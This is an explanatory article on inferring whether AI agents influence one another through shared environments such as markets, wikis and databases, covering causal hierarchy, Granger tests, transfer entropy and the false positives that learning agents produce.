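# Inferring influence between AI agents from traces of a shared environment

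## Agents that influence each other through a shared environment

Inferring influence between AI agents from traces means using the records left in a shared environment to work out whether one agent changed what another did, even though no message passed between them. An agent is a software system that observes an environment and acts on it according to its own policy, which may be a language model, a learned pricing policy or a fixed rule such as "undercut the cheapest rival by one cent". A shared environment is anything that several agents can read and change, such as a market, a content platform or a database. Inferring influence is difficult partly because the agents often belong to different companies, and each company logs only its own agents.

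For example, two online shops might use repricing agents, A and B. Agent A lowers the price of a kettle on its product page. An hour later, agent B fetches that page during its regular check of competitors' pages, applies its own rule and lowers its price too. A never addressed B, and B's request looked like any customer's. Agents can also influence each other through posts and stored values. One agent might publish a claim that another finds by search and repeats, or save an exchange rate in a shared cache that another uses to compute an invoice.

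Coordination through marks in a shared medium is called stigmergy, a term from the study of termite nests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations, and task queues as the forms it takes among language-model agents. *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026) formally describes stigmergy as a loop that requires no direct channel between agents. The medium has a state at each step. Each agent has an observation function that determines what it can read of that state, a test for whether to act, and a response map from observations to actions. An update rule then turns the old state and the action into a new state.

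Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether language models coordinate through a shared environment when nobody tells them that others are present. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a key-value store (a simple database of named entries), which the instructions described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the agents needed each other's result. In one run, one agent could work out that the digits of 861298 sum to 34, another that the digits of 659838 sum to 39, and both had to report the product, 1326. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents got it right in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version of the experiment. When the researchers gave each agent a private store instead, with the same interface and instructions, success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions.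 This comparison isolates the effect of sharing, but it required control over the store, which an outsider with only the store's history does not have.

### Why ordinary tracing finds no link

Engineers normally find out which program triggered which by following calls. *Context propagation*, a page in the documentation of the open-source tracing standard OpenTelemetry, describes the mechanism. When service A calls service B, it sends a trace ID and a span ID that identifies the particular piece of work, and B links its own work to them. This produces a call record, which is a log entry showing that one system invoked or messaged another.

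In the example of the two shops, A's agent calls A's web server to change the price, and B's agent calls the same server an hour later to fetch the page. Each call has its own trace, and no identifier passes from the first to the second because a price on a web page doesn't carry one. Even a direct call can lose its identifiers when it enters or leaves a company's systems. OpenTelemetry advises caution about accepting identifiers from outside, because an attacker could forge them, and about sending them out, because they could reveal how a company's systems work.

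Distributed-systems researchers described this gap decades ago. Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the limitations of causally and totally ordered communication*, gave the example of a factory in which one copy of a control program handles the command to start a production lot and another copy handles the command to stop it. Both copies update a common database and then broadcast the change. The database is a hidden channel: it determines which command came first, but the messaging system has no access to that information and may deliver "stop" before "start". Their remedy was a version number on each database record, which lets recipients sort the messages correctly. This works when one party runs the database and everyone passes the numbers on, but competitors have little reason to do so. They also warned of the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a message a program received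 must have caused the message it sent afterwards.

*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) addresses the different case of a system with complete logs. It builds a graph from execution logs, with edges for consecutive steps of one agent, for messages sent and received, and for data produced and consumed. It then walks backwards from an error to rank the likely root causes. It ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 synthetic failures, on a benchmark that assumes accurate execution logging. Two competing shops, by contrast, have no single log that records both ends of an edge between them.

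### Three kinds of trace and what they omit

What remains is the trace, the time-stamped record of the environment itself: a price series, a content stream or a state history.

A price series records each seller's price over time, but not the costs, stock levels or demand forecasts behind each price, or which agent looked at which rival's page before acting. If the collector samples once a day, the series also misses any change that a seller reversed between samples.

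A content stream is the sequence of posts, edits and comments on a platform, with times and account names, and it can leave out much of what agents did. Between May and July 2026, language-model agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote to a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, reconstructed the episode from the wiki's archive, which holds 14,591 saved revisions but no record of a successful read. Of the agents' attempts to save, 59% left no archived version. Names don't reliably show who was acting, since 3,103 appear in the archive but Lütje estimates that there were roughly 800 to 1,400 separate evaluation episodes.

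A state history is the succession of values in a database, cache or ledger. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) treats the state of a blockchain as a medium of this kind. A public blockchain keeps every committed change, but it doesn't record when someone reads a balance from a local copy. Many ordinary stores keep less of their history. In one run of Abrahamsson's experiment, two agents happened to save different numbers under the same name, and the later value, 77, replaced the earlier 52. A snapshot taken afterwards would not show the 52 or which agent wrote either number.

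Environments usually record writes but not reads, because a write has to persist in order to work, while reads change nothing and are far more numerous. The wiki's operator did publish a log of requests, which shows 1,987,122 read requests and 33,532 write attempts in June alone, a ratio of about 59 to 1.

A read record, meaning a log of which agent read which item and when, would help a good deal in inferring influence, but it would not be conclusive. Lütje found this when using the request log to study how agents on the wiki had adopted a tag for marking their progress. Among names that had earlier requested a page carrying the tag, 70.5% went on to use it, against 46.4% of the rest. Lütje at first took the difference as evidence that the tag had spread by reading. But close to half of those requesters had only opened the edit form of the page they were about to write on. With that page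 excluded, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 10.3, and Lütje withdrew the interpretation. The log also records requests but not responses, so it doesn't show whether the agents received the text.

A confirmed read does not establish influence either. In Abrahamsson's experiment, the agent that had saved 52 later read back the other agent's 77, noted that the value was wrong, and submitted 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore count reads as access and test for influence separately, by changing what the store contains or which agents can see it.

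### Three questions about one link

If B's price cut did follow A's, at least three questions are still open, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for an answer to another.

A has predictive influence on B if A's past improves forecasts of B's next move beyond what B's own past provides. The Granger test checks for this influence, and it is enough for someone who only wants to forecast B's prices.

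A has interventional influence on B if changing A's price from outside, and leaving everything else to respond, would change B's action. A regulator who is thinking of restricting A's pricing rule needs to know whether A has this influence, because the restriction would be a change of this kind.

Did A's action bring about this outcome, on this occasion? A customer who overpaid on one particular Tuesday wants to know whether A's move was an actual cause of that price. It is little help to hear that A influences B on average. (Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have given actual causation a formal definition, and it is more intricate than "without A, no B".)

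### The two-shop example

A small example helps distinguish these questions. Let a(t) and b(t) be the deviations, in dollars, of the two shops' prices from their usual levels in hour t.

In the follower case, A moves its price for reasons of its own, and B reacts an hour later:

a(t) = an independent draw each hour, with mean 0 and variance 1

b(t) = 0.6·a(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is independent noise with variance 0.64

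In the common-cost case the shops ignore each other. Both buy from one supplier, whose cost c(t) varies as a(t) did in the follower case, with independent hourly draws from the same distribution. A passes the cost on at once. The news reaches B an hour late, and B passes on 60% of it:

a(t) = c(t)

b(t) = 0.6·c(t−1) + e(t), with the same noise

An analyst who has only the two price series cannot tell the follower case from the common-cost case, no matter how much data they have or which statistic they use. In both cases, b has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with A's price an hour earlier. In the common-cost case, a(t−1) always equals c(t−1), so B's equation can be rewritten as b(t) = 0.6·a(t−1) + e(t), which is the follower's equation. The two cases therefore produce the same probability distribution over every possible pair of price histories.

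But the two cases respond differently if someone outside the system raises A's price by 1. In the follower case, B's price is 0.6 higher an hour later. In the common-cost case, B's price is unaffected, because the supplier's cost hasn't changed and B never looked at A's price. The cases differ in what caused A's price to move, which the price data doesn't show.

### Pearl's levels and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem

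Each case is a structural causal model, the standard formal object in this field. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four parts: a set of variables outside the model, a set of variables inside it, a function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and from outside variables, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. In the common-cost case, the two prices are inside variables, while the supplier's cost and the noise are outside variables. An intervention replaces the chosen variable's function with the imposed value and leaves every other function unchanged. Setting a to x is usually written do(a = x), to distinguish it from observing that a equals x.

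Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns what one can expect of B after observing A. Intervention concerns what B will do if someone sets A's price. Counterfactuals concern how something that has already happened would have gone under different conditions. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) puts counterfactuals at the top because anyone who can answer them can also answer questions at the other two levels. For example, someone who can work out what would have happened had the price been double can also predict the effect of doubling it.

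The counterfactual calculation for the two shops takes three steps. The first is to infer the noise. If A's deviation was 2 in one hour and B's was 1.5 in the next, both models imply that the noise was 1.5 − 0.6·2 = 0.3. The second is to set A's deviation to 0 while keeping that noise and, in the common-cost model, the supplier's cost of 2. The third is to recompute B's price, which would have been 0.3 above its usual level if B follows A, but still 1.5 above it if B was responding to late cost news.

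| Level | Question about the two shops | Follower | Common cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Expected b(t) after observing a(t−1) = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intervention | Change in b(t) if someone raises a(t−1) by 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | b(t) had a(t−1) been 0, when in fact a(t−1) = 2 and b(t) = 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The example was constructed to show the problem, but the problem is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level leave some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. For any model in which the variables depend on each other, the proof constructs another model with the same observational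 data, in which every variable depends only on a single hidden one. The common-cost case is a small example of such a model. The theorem assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values, as prices in whole cents within some range do. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also covers infinite models and shows that the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones there either.

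Interventions can't always settle counterfactuals. Suppose each shop can only cut its price or hold it. In one world, B decides by tossing a fair coin and ignores A. In another, B tosses the coin and copies A on heads but does the opposite of A on tails. An experimenter who controls A's price will find in both worlds that B cuts half the time whatever A does, so A's average effect on B is zero. But in the second world, B would have acted differently on every occasion if A had, whereas in the first it never would have. If B follows a fixed rule with no randomness, experiments do settle the counterfactuals, at least in finite models.

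Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly. The theorem applies to data with no assumptions added. An analyst who can defend an assumption about the mechanism, such as that no cost shock reaches both shops, can often infer the effect of a change from observed prices, though the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption.

### Hidden common causes, false positives and feedback

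The supplier's cost is a hidden common cause, or confounder, which is an unrecorded factor that drives two agents and makes them look linked. A confounder can also reverse a ranking, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and another to everyone else, and age also lowers the chance of recovery. If 40% of patients would recover if everyone received the first treatment, and 20% if everyone received the second, the records show recovery rates of 0% and 25%, so the worse treatment looks better. On a shared platform, many factors can confound in the same way, including a supplier's cost, a news story, a holiday or a common underlying language model. The obvious remedy is to measure the factor, where possible, and adjust for it.

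A method's false-positive rate is the share of cases without influence in which it reports a link anyway, so the rate depends on what counts as influence. Given 100 hours of prices from the common-cost case, the estimated dependence of b(t) on a(t−1) will typically lie more than seven standard errors from zero, so a test of prediction will flag the pair practically every time. That result is correct as a claim about prediction but a false positive as a claim about what would happen if A changed its price, and a longer record only makes the false positive look more certain. A test's advertised error rate of 5% applies to the question the test was designed to answer and may not hold for other questions.

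The other main source of trouble is feedback, where each agent's action affects the other's later action through the environment. In the follower case, A would also respond to B if we added 0.3·b(t−1) to A's equation. A one-off rise of 1 in A's price would then raise B's by 0.6 an hour later, A's own by 0.18 an hour after that, and B's again by about 0.11 in the third hour. Each shop's past prices would help to predict the other's, and both shops would be followers. The definitions above rule out circular causation, but they still apply if each hour has its own variables, because A at nine o'clock affects B at ten, which affects A at eleven. If the data contain only one price per shop per day, the whole exchange falls within a single row and its order is lost.

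## Granger causality in price series

The Granger test is used to find out whether one price series helps predict another. An analyst forecasts B's price from B's own past, forecasts it again with A's past added, and checks whether the errors shrink by more than chance would explain. If they do, econometricians say that A "Granger-causes" B. Clive Granger proposed the definition in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), following a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

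### The two regressions

The first forecast comes from the restricted regression, which uses only B's last p prices:

b(t) = α + β₁·b(t−1) + … + βₚ·b(t−p) + u(t)

The full regression adds A's last p prices:

b(t) = α′ + β′₁·b(t−1) + … + β′ₚ·b(t−p) + γ₁·a(t−1) + … + γₚ·a(t−p) + v(t)

Here u(t) and v(t) are the forecast errors, and least squares picks the coefficients. If A's past is no help, every γ is zero. But the estimated γs will never be exactly zero, and the full regression always fits the record at least as well as the restricted one, because it has p more coefficients to adjust. The F test allows for this. If RSS is the sum of squared errors and T the number of hours, then

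F = [(RSS restricted − RSS full) / p] ÷ [RSS full / (T − 2p − 1)]

F tends to be near 1 when A's past is useless and larger when it helps.

The analyst also has to choose the number of lags, p. *From Data Acquisition to Lag Modeling* (2025), which applies the test to Chinese stock returns at the 5% level, uses the p that minimizes the Bayesian Information Criterion, ln(RSS/T) + p·ln(T)/T. With 100 hours of data, each additional lag adds 0.046 to the second term, so it has to reduce the sum of squared errors (RSS) by about 4.5% to be worth including.

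In the two-shop example, B's price is independent from one hour to the next, so its own past doesn't help forecast it and the restricted error variance is B's full variance, 1. Adding a(t−1) leaves only the noise, with variance 0.64. In a typical record of 100 hours, F is about 36 ÷ (64/97), or 55, and anything above 4 is significant at the 5% level. With the roles swapped, F stays near 1 because A's price is a fresh draw each hour and B's past can't help forecast it, so the test identifies the direction of the link as well as its presence.

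F grows with the length of the record, so it's a poor measure of how strong the link is. The usual measure of strength is due to another econometrician, John Geweke:

ln(restricted variance / full variance) = ln(1/0.64) = 0.446

It is zero when A's past doesn't help. (For jointly Gaussian series it is exactly twice the transfer entropy, an information-theoretic measure.)

The measure is 0.446 in both the follower case and the common-cost case because the two produce the same distribution of prices. Elvira (2026) warns in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that the name "Granger causality" can mislead for this reason.

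The false link in the common-cost case comes from the delay. If the cost news reached both shops in the same hour, their prices would still be correlated, but neither shop's past prices would help to forecast the other's. Simulations by Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, show the same pattern, with common inputs producing false links only when they are delayed. Simultaneous news prevents the false link only if cost shocks are independent from hour to hour. If costs persist, A's last price is a better guide to the current cost level than B's noisier price, so A's past prices again help to forecast B's.

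### Indirect links and the conditional test

Now suppose there is a third shop, C, which watches A, while B watches only C. Let s(t) be the deviation of C's price from its usual level:

s(t) = 0.8·a(t−1) + noise with variance 0.36

b(t) = 0.6·s(t−1) + noise with variance 0.64

All three prices have variance 1. A's price affects B's two hours later with a coefficient of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so in a pairwise test of A and B with two lags, the error variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.48² = 0.77. Geweke's measure is 0.26, and the link will be significant in a long enough record even though B never looked at A's price.

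The conditional version of the test includes C's past in both regressions. The restricted variance is then already 0.64, and A's past can't lower it further, so the measure falls to zero. If an analyst has recorded the supplier's cost, including its past in both regressions also removes the link in the common-cost case.

An agent can have interventional influence on another even when the conditional measure between them is zero. In the chain, for example, raising A's price by 1 raises B's by 0.48 two hours later. A regulator who wants to know what restricting A would do has to follow the whole path from A through C to B. If C's prices are missing from the record, the pairwise test still detects a real effect, as Elvira points out, and the only mistake is to read it as a direct link. That mistake is milder than inferring a link when a hidden common cause drives both prices, because then A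 has no effect on B at all.

Conditioning requires many more coefficients as the market grows. A model of n sellers with p lags has p·n² coefficients, so 20 sellers and 12 lags need 4,800. One remedy is to penalise coefficient size during estimation, which sets many coefficients to zero. Another is PCMCI, which first prunes the list of candidate causes for each series and then tests each remaining link, conditioning only on the likely causes of the two series involved. Elvira notes that PCMCI still assumes that the analyst has observed every relevant driver.

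### What Granger claimed and assumed

Granger's original definition is far more demanding than the two regressions. It compares a forecast from all the information in the universe with a forecast from all of it except A's past. Both sets would include the supplier's cost, so in the common-cost case dropping A's past would not make the forecast worse, and A would not count as a cause. Granger called the use of all information the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definition and replaced the universe with a chosen set of series. The result therefore depends on which series are chosen, and Granger warned that leaving out one that drives both of the others could produce "spurious causality".

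Hendry (2017) argues in *Granger Causality* that common practice now differs greatly from the definition. Researchers add lags of one variable to a model of another and check whether the lags are significant. This tests their relevance given the variables at hand, and Hendry says that treating it as a test of causality "certainly confuses correlations with causes". Omitted drivers or badly measured prices can also hide a genuine link, so an insignificant result doesn't rule out influence from A.

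Granger's *Testing for Causality* (1980, reprinted 2001) recommends testing on data not used to fit the model, and treating the result as Bayesian evidence that shifts a prior belief but doesn't settle the question. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) took this approach when testing whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, and regarded out-of-sample forecasts as the best evidence. For the two shops, this would mean estimating both regressions on one month of prices and comparing their forecast errors in the next.

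The definition also assumes that relations are stable over time. Repricing agents may well violate this, because an owner can change a rule at any time. *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality* (2025) gives an example from the CSI 300, an index of Chinese shares. In data for 2020–2023, prices Granger-caused trading volumes, but only once the model included seven lags, and volumes did not Granger-cause prices at all. In data for 2021–2024, which overlaps the first period by three years, the test found links in both directions at every lag length from two to ten.

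The lags have to cover the agents' reaction time. In the chain, a pairwise test with one lag would have missed A's effect on B, because the effect takes two hours to arrive. The sampling interval matters too. Granger noted that one-way influence can look like feedback when data are collected too infrequently.

Finally, the prices need some randomness. Granger accepted that a series perfectly predictable from its own past can't count as a cause or an effect. This matters for fixed pricing rules. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) mentions a used textbook that two competing algorithms drove to $23 million. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other responded with 1.270589 times the first's. Each price therefore rose by a factor of about 1.268 per round, so its last value was enough to predict it perfectly.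 Adding the rival's past prices would not improve the forecast, so the Granger test would find no influence in either direction, even though each seller set its price entirely from the other's.

### Trending prices

Drifting prices can also make shops appear linked when they have nothing in common, not even a supplier. The standard model of a drifting price is the random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus an independent random step. Two unrelated walks often rise or fall together for long stretches, and a regression that treats each hour as independent evidence counts the same drift many times.

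Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how severe this problem is. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about 5 of 100 runs, but it did so in 76. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the figure rose to 96. Longer series make the problem worse. The econometrician Peter Phillips proved that the usual test statistic for two independent walks grows without limit as the sample size increases.

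These regressions related price levels without including the dependent variable's own past. The Granger test includes it, which removes much of the risk of false positives. Granger and Newbold list this among the usual remedies but doubt that any of them is a complete cure. They recommend taking first differences, which means using changes in price instead of levels. In their simulations, differencing reduced the false positives for a pair of random walks from 76 to 8 in 100.

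Differencing discards useful information when one agent follows another. Suppose B closes half the gap between its price and A's every hour. Both prices may wander anywhere, but the gap between them stays small, a pattern that econometricians call cointegration. B's next move depends on the gap, which is the accumulated result of all past changes, and a regression on the last few changes captures only part of it. Estima, a maker of econometric software, warns in its documentation that a model in differences is misspecified for such series. The usual solution is to add the last gap to the regression as a separate variable. Regressions on the prices of sellers that match each other are likely to need this variable, so an analyst looking for followers shouldn't difference the data automatically.

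### Looking for followers in real markets

In an early large study, Chen and colleagues searched public price data for algorithmic sellers. They collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon Marketplace in autumn 2014 and late summer 2015, visiting each product's list of sellers every 25 minutes. They scraped web pages because Amazon's data interface returned prices without the sellers' identities.

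"An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace" compared each seller's price for each product over time with three targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own price. It flagged a seller as probably algorithmic if the seller's price had changed at least 20 times and had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with a target (p ≤ 0.05). The 543 flagged sellers made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those that had changed the price of some product at least 20 times. Lowering the threshold to 10 changes raised the count to 918. The researchers had no independent record of which sellers used pricing software, so they couldn't calculate an error rate.

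The result is decent evidence that many sellers tied their prices to the market, but much weaker evidence of who followed whom. The correlation compares prices at the same moment and doesn't account for which changed first, so two sellers with a common supplier could both pass. The lowest price also belongs to different rivals at different times, so matching it doesn't identify a leader. The method would find nothing in the two-shop example, where prices in the same hour are uncorrelated. It can work on Amazon because prices there often stay the same for a while, so a fast follower spends most of its time at or near the price it has matched.

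Chen and colleagues released their price data, so another researcher could run a lagged test on them. The test would need to treat timing carefully, because the old price sometimes reappeared briefly after a change, and Amazon says it can take up to 15 minutes for all its systems to show the new one. Errors like these can create false links between series. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) cite an earlier proof that measurement noise can make two series appear to influence each other when no such feedback exists.

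Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, extended the correlation approach to data on 2 million Amazon products. They estimated how common pricing algorithms are in each product category, then studied how algorithm use relates to price levels. They didn't need to know which seller had moved first, so their work doesn't settle the question of direction.

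*LLM as a Risk Manager* (2026) tests for direction in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. It uses the Granger test to find pairs of contracts in which one price leads the other, and a language model to filter the pairs by meaning. A lead shows that news tends to reach one market before the other, which may be all a trader needs. But because each price combines the trades of everyone in that market, we can't tell from it whether any particular trading agent was watching another.

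A laboratory market can provide the missing check. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants acting as sellers design pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. The sellers take turns, which makes their strategies easier to identify. The experimenters have the rules, so they know which prices each seller responds to. Running the Granger test on the price series and comparing its results with the rules would give the error rate that the Amazon data can't provide, at least for a market this simple.

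## Transfer entropy in action and text streams

The regressions in the Granger test detect influence only when one price tends to rise or fall in proportion to another. Many agents instead switch between two prices, decide whether to post, or write a paragraph. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures predictive influence for any kind of action, provided the analyst can estimate how probable each action was.

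### The definition and the two shops

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an action with possible values of probability p, it is the sum of −p·log p over those values, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. The transfer entropy from A to B is

T(A→B) = H(b(t) | B's past) − H(b(t) | B's past and A's past)

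Transfer entropy from A to B is how much A's past reduces the uncertainty about B's next action for someone who already knows B's past. It equals the conditional mutual information between A's past and B's next action, given B's past. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A's past adds nothing to the forecast. It is measured in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, or in nats with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

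If the prices in the two-shop example are normally distributed, the calculation is short. A normal variable with variance σ² has an entropy of ½·ln(2πe·σ²). The error variances are the ones from the Granger test, 1 without A's last price and 0.64 with it. The constants cancel:

T(A→B) = ½·ln(1/0.64) = 0.223 nats, or 0.32 bits

Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in 2009 that transfer entropy is half of Geweke's measure for all Gaussian variables. For Gaussian prices, it therefore adds nothing to the regressions. Like them, it can't distinguish one agent following another's prices from both responding to a common cost.

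### Switching rules, and why the quantity need not be a flow

Transfer entropy can detect influence that a linear regression misses. For example, two shops, A and B, each have a high price and a low price. A picks one at random every hour. B switches its price if A's last price was low, and keeps it otherwise. A linear regression finds nothing, because a low price at A is followed equally often by a high and a low price at B. But B's next price can be predicted with certainty from both shops' last prices, and no better than a coin toss from B's past alone. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two prices.

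The rule is an "exclusive or". James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) use it in *Information Flows?* to argue that transfer entropy doesn't measure a flow of information. Neither A's past nor B's past helps predict B on its own. The one bit gained each hour comes from combining them, so it doesn't belong to either shop and shouldn't be described as moving from A to B. An analyst who started with A's past and then added B's would credit the whole bit to B.

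The measure can also miss influence. Suppose a third shop sets its price to the exclusive or of A's and B's last prices, which are both random. The transfer entropy to the third shop is zero from A and B individually, although together they determine its price. Conditioning on B's past raises A's transfer entropy from 0 to 1 bit. Similarly, the coin-tossing shop described earlier copied A on heads and did the opposite on tails, so A's price helps to predict its price only if the record includes the coin.

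In the switching example, A does have interventional influence, because changing A's price would change B's next price every time. But it would be wrong to treat the 1 bit as an amount that came from A, for example when ranking agents by influence or dividing responsibility among them. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, but they object to drawing a network with an arrow for every positive value, since arrows between pairs can't represent a joint dependence.

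The size of the transfer entropy is even less meaningful when an agent follows a fixed rule on a continuous scale. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that under mild conditions the transfer entropy is then either zero or infinite. If B copies A's last price exactly, for instance, knowing A's price reduces a continuum of possible prices for B to a single value. Real prices come in whole cents, so the result is finite, but it depends on the rounding. Recording the same prices to the nearest ten cents would lower it by about log₂10, or 3.3 bits. The transfer entropy between the two textbook sellers on Amazon, by contrast, was zero, for the same reason that the Granger test would have missed their influence.

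### Estimation from a finite record

An analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the trace. For actions with a few possible values, the simplest way is to count how often each action followed each combination of past actions. The resulting estimates of transfer entropy are too high on average, because some combinations will seem informative by chance.

The bias grows quickly with the number of lags. Suppose each shop either cuts its price or doesn't in each of 1,000 hours, and neither shop influences the other. With one lag per shop, the standard large-sample approximation gives an average estimate of 0.001 nats. With three lags per shop, there are 64 combinations of past actions, and the average rises to 0.028 nats.

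Statisticians have formulas for estimating this bias and subtracting it. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011), in *Information Transfer in Social Media*, tried one on simulated pairs of users and found that it removed most of the error in short records, but not all. When they deleted a random share of the simulated events, the estimated transfer entropy fell drastically, even with 500 days of activity. A collector who sees only some of an agent's actions may therefore miss a real link.

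Because of the bias, a positive estimate isn't evidence of influence until the analyst knows what values chance would produce. Analysts usually estimate these values from surrogate data. They shuffle A's actions, leave B's in order, and recompute the transfer entropy. Shuffling destroys any link between the two sequences but keeps the number of times A took each action, so the bias is about the same as in the real data. With 200 shuffles, a link is significant at the 5% level if at most nine of the shuffled values equal or exceed the real one.

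### Learning agents that never met

Shuffling also removes any gradual change in A's behaviour, which can invalidate the test. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured how serious this problem is, using agents they knew to be unconnected.

Most of the agents were Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward for each action in each situation. They usually choose the action with the highest estimate and otherwise explore by acting at random. The exploration rate started at 100% and fell to 2% by round 7,823 of a 12,000-round run. The agents played one of two games. In the public goods game, each agent cooperates or defects and then sees only how many cooperated. In the congestion game, agents advance along a corridor, and their payoff depends on how many arrive together.

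For each game, Papadopoulos and Psannis took 2,000 pairs of agents from separate runs, so neither agent in a pair could have influenced the other. A sound test at the 5% level should flag about 100 of these pairs. The shuffling test flagged all 2,000 in the public goods game and 1,999 in the congestion game.

As a simplified example, suppose two unconnected shops, A and B, each cut their prices in 50% of hours during the first half of a record, while their agents are exploring, and in 2% of hours during the second half. If A has just cut its price, it is almost certainly the first half, and B's chance of cutting is 48%. If A has not, B's chance is only 18%. A's action helps to predict B's because it indicates which half of the record it is. Shuffling spreads A's cuts evenly over the whole record and removes this information, so the transfer entropy of the original series stands out above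 the shuffled values even though neither shop influences the other.

Papadopoulos and Psannis confirmed the role of exploration by changing its rate. When they fixed the rate at 2% from the start, the test flagged 23.5% of pairs in the public goods game. Falling exploration is therefore the main cause but not the only one. They attribute at least part of the remainder to learning, which also changes behaviour over time. With neural-network agents, the remainder was 44.0%. The test still flagged every pair when each agent's exploration declined at its own rate, or when the declines started from different levels.

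The problem also occurs without agents. The test flagged all 2,000 pairs of random binary sequences in which the probability of a 1 fell from 0.50 to 0.02, but only 5.80% of pairs when the probability stayed constant at the same average. It flagged every pair even when the probability rose in one sequence and fell in the other. This resembles the false links that Granger and Newbold found between random walks, although these series are bounded and contain no random walk.

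These pairs came from separate runs, whereas real agents share an environment. Papadopoulos and Psannis therefore put learners in the same match as agents that ignored their observations and cooperated less and less often on a fixed schedule. Nothing could influence such an agent, but the test flagged influence in 93.83% of pairs where a learner was the supposed source, and in 100.00% of pairs where both agents ignored their observations.

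### Comparing the remedies

Several quick fixes fail. A circular shift moves A's series by a random number of rounds and wraps the end around to the beginning. This preserves the pattern within the series, including its trend, but the trend no longer lines up with B's. The false-positive rate stayed at 100% in the public goods game and 98.2% in the congestion game. Conditioning on one or two other agents' actions left it at 100%. Ignoring small values doesn't work either, because a cutoff high enough to remove all the false links would also have discarded 21.7% of the genuine ones. Taking differences lowered the rate to 5.0%, but the result then describes changes in the agents' actions, not the actions themselves.

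Three remedies worked better. The first drops the training phase and analyses only rounds 8,000 to 12,000, after exploration has levelled off. The second conditions on training time by dividing the run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and including the block number as a known input to the forecast. Its surrogates shuffle A's actions only within blocks. The third also shuffles within time blocks but keeps the ordinary transfer entropy, so each shuffled series retains A's gradual decline.

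The table gives each remedy's false-positive rate in three settings. Papadopoulos and Psannis also added real links to the one-learner public goods data by making B copy A's previous action 4% of the time, and the last column shows how many of these links each remedy detected.

| Remedy | Public goods, one learner per run | Public goods, four learners | Congestion, four learners | Added links found |
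|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the training phase | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% | 48.5% |
| Conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% | 58.0% |
| Shuffling within time blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% | 82.5% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, the only remedy that kept the rate near 5% in both games in their original setups. But the public goods game originally had only one learner per run, playing against an agent that always defected. With four learners, every remedy flagged too many pairs, and the gap between 8.20% and 9.80% was not statistically significant. Papadopoulos and Psannis couldn't explain why these agents' behaviour kept drifting. A market is likely to contain several learning agents, so the four-learner column is probably the most relevant for anyone studying markets.

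The untreated test flagged 100% of pairs both when there was no link and when B copied A 32% of the time, so a positive result from it carries no information. Each remedy missed more than half of the added links when B copied A 2% of the time, so a negative result doesn't establish independence.

The ranking in the last column depends on the kind of link. The comparison puts dropping the training phase at a disadvantage, because A's actions hardly vary in the remaining rounds. When the influence travelled through a slow trend, dropping the training phase found 57.50% of links, compared with 43.17% for shuffling within blocks, which treats a slow trend as background. Shuffling within blocks also fails when behaviour changes quickly. Its false-positive rate rose to 31.75% in synthetic sequences whose probabilities changed noticeably within a block.

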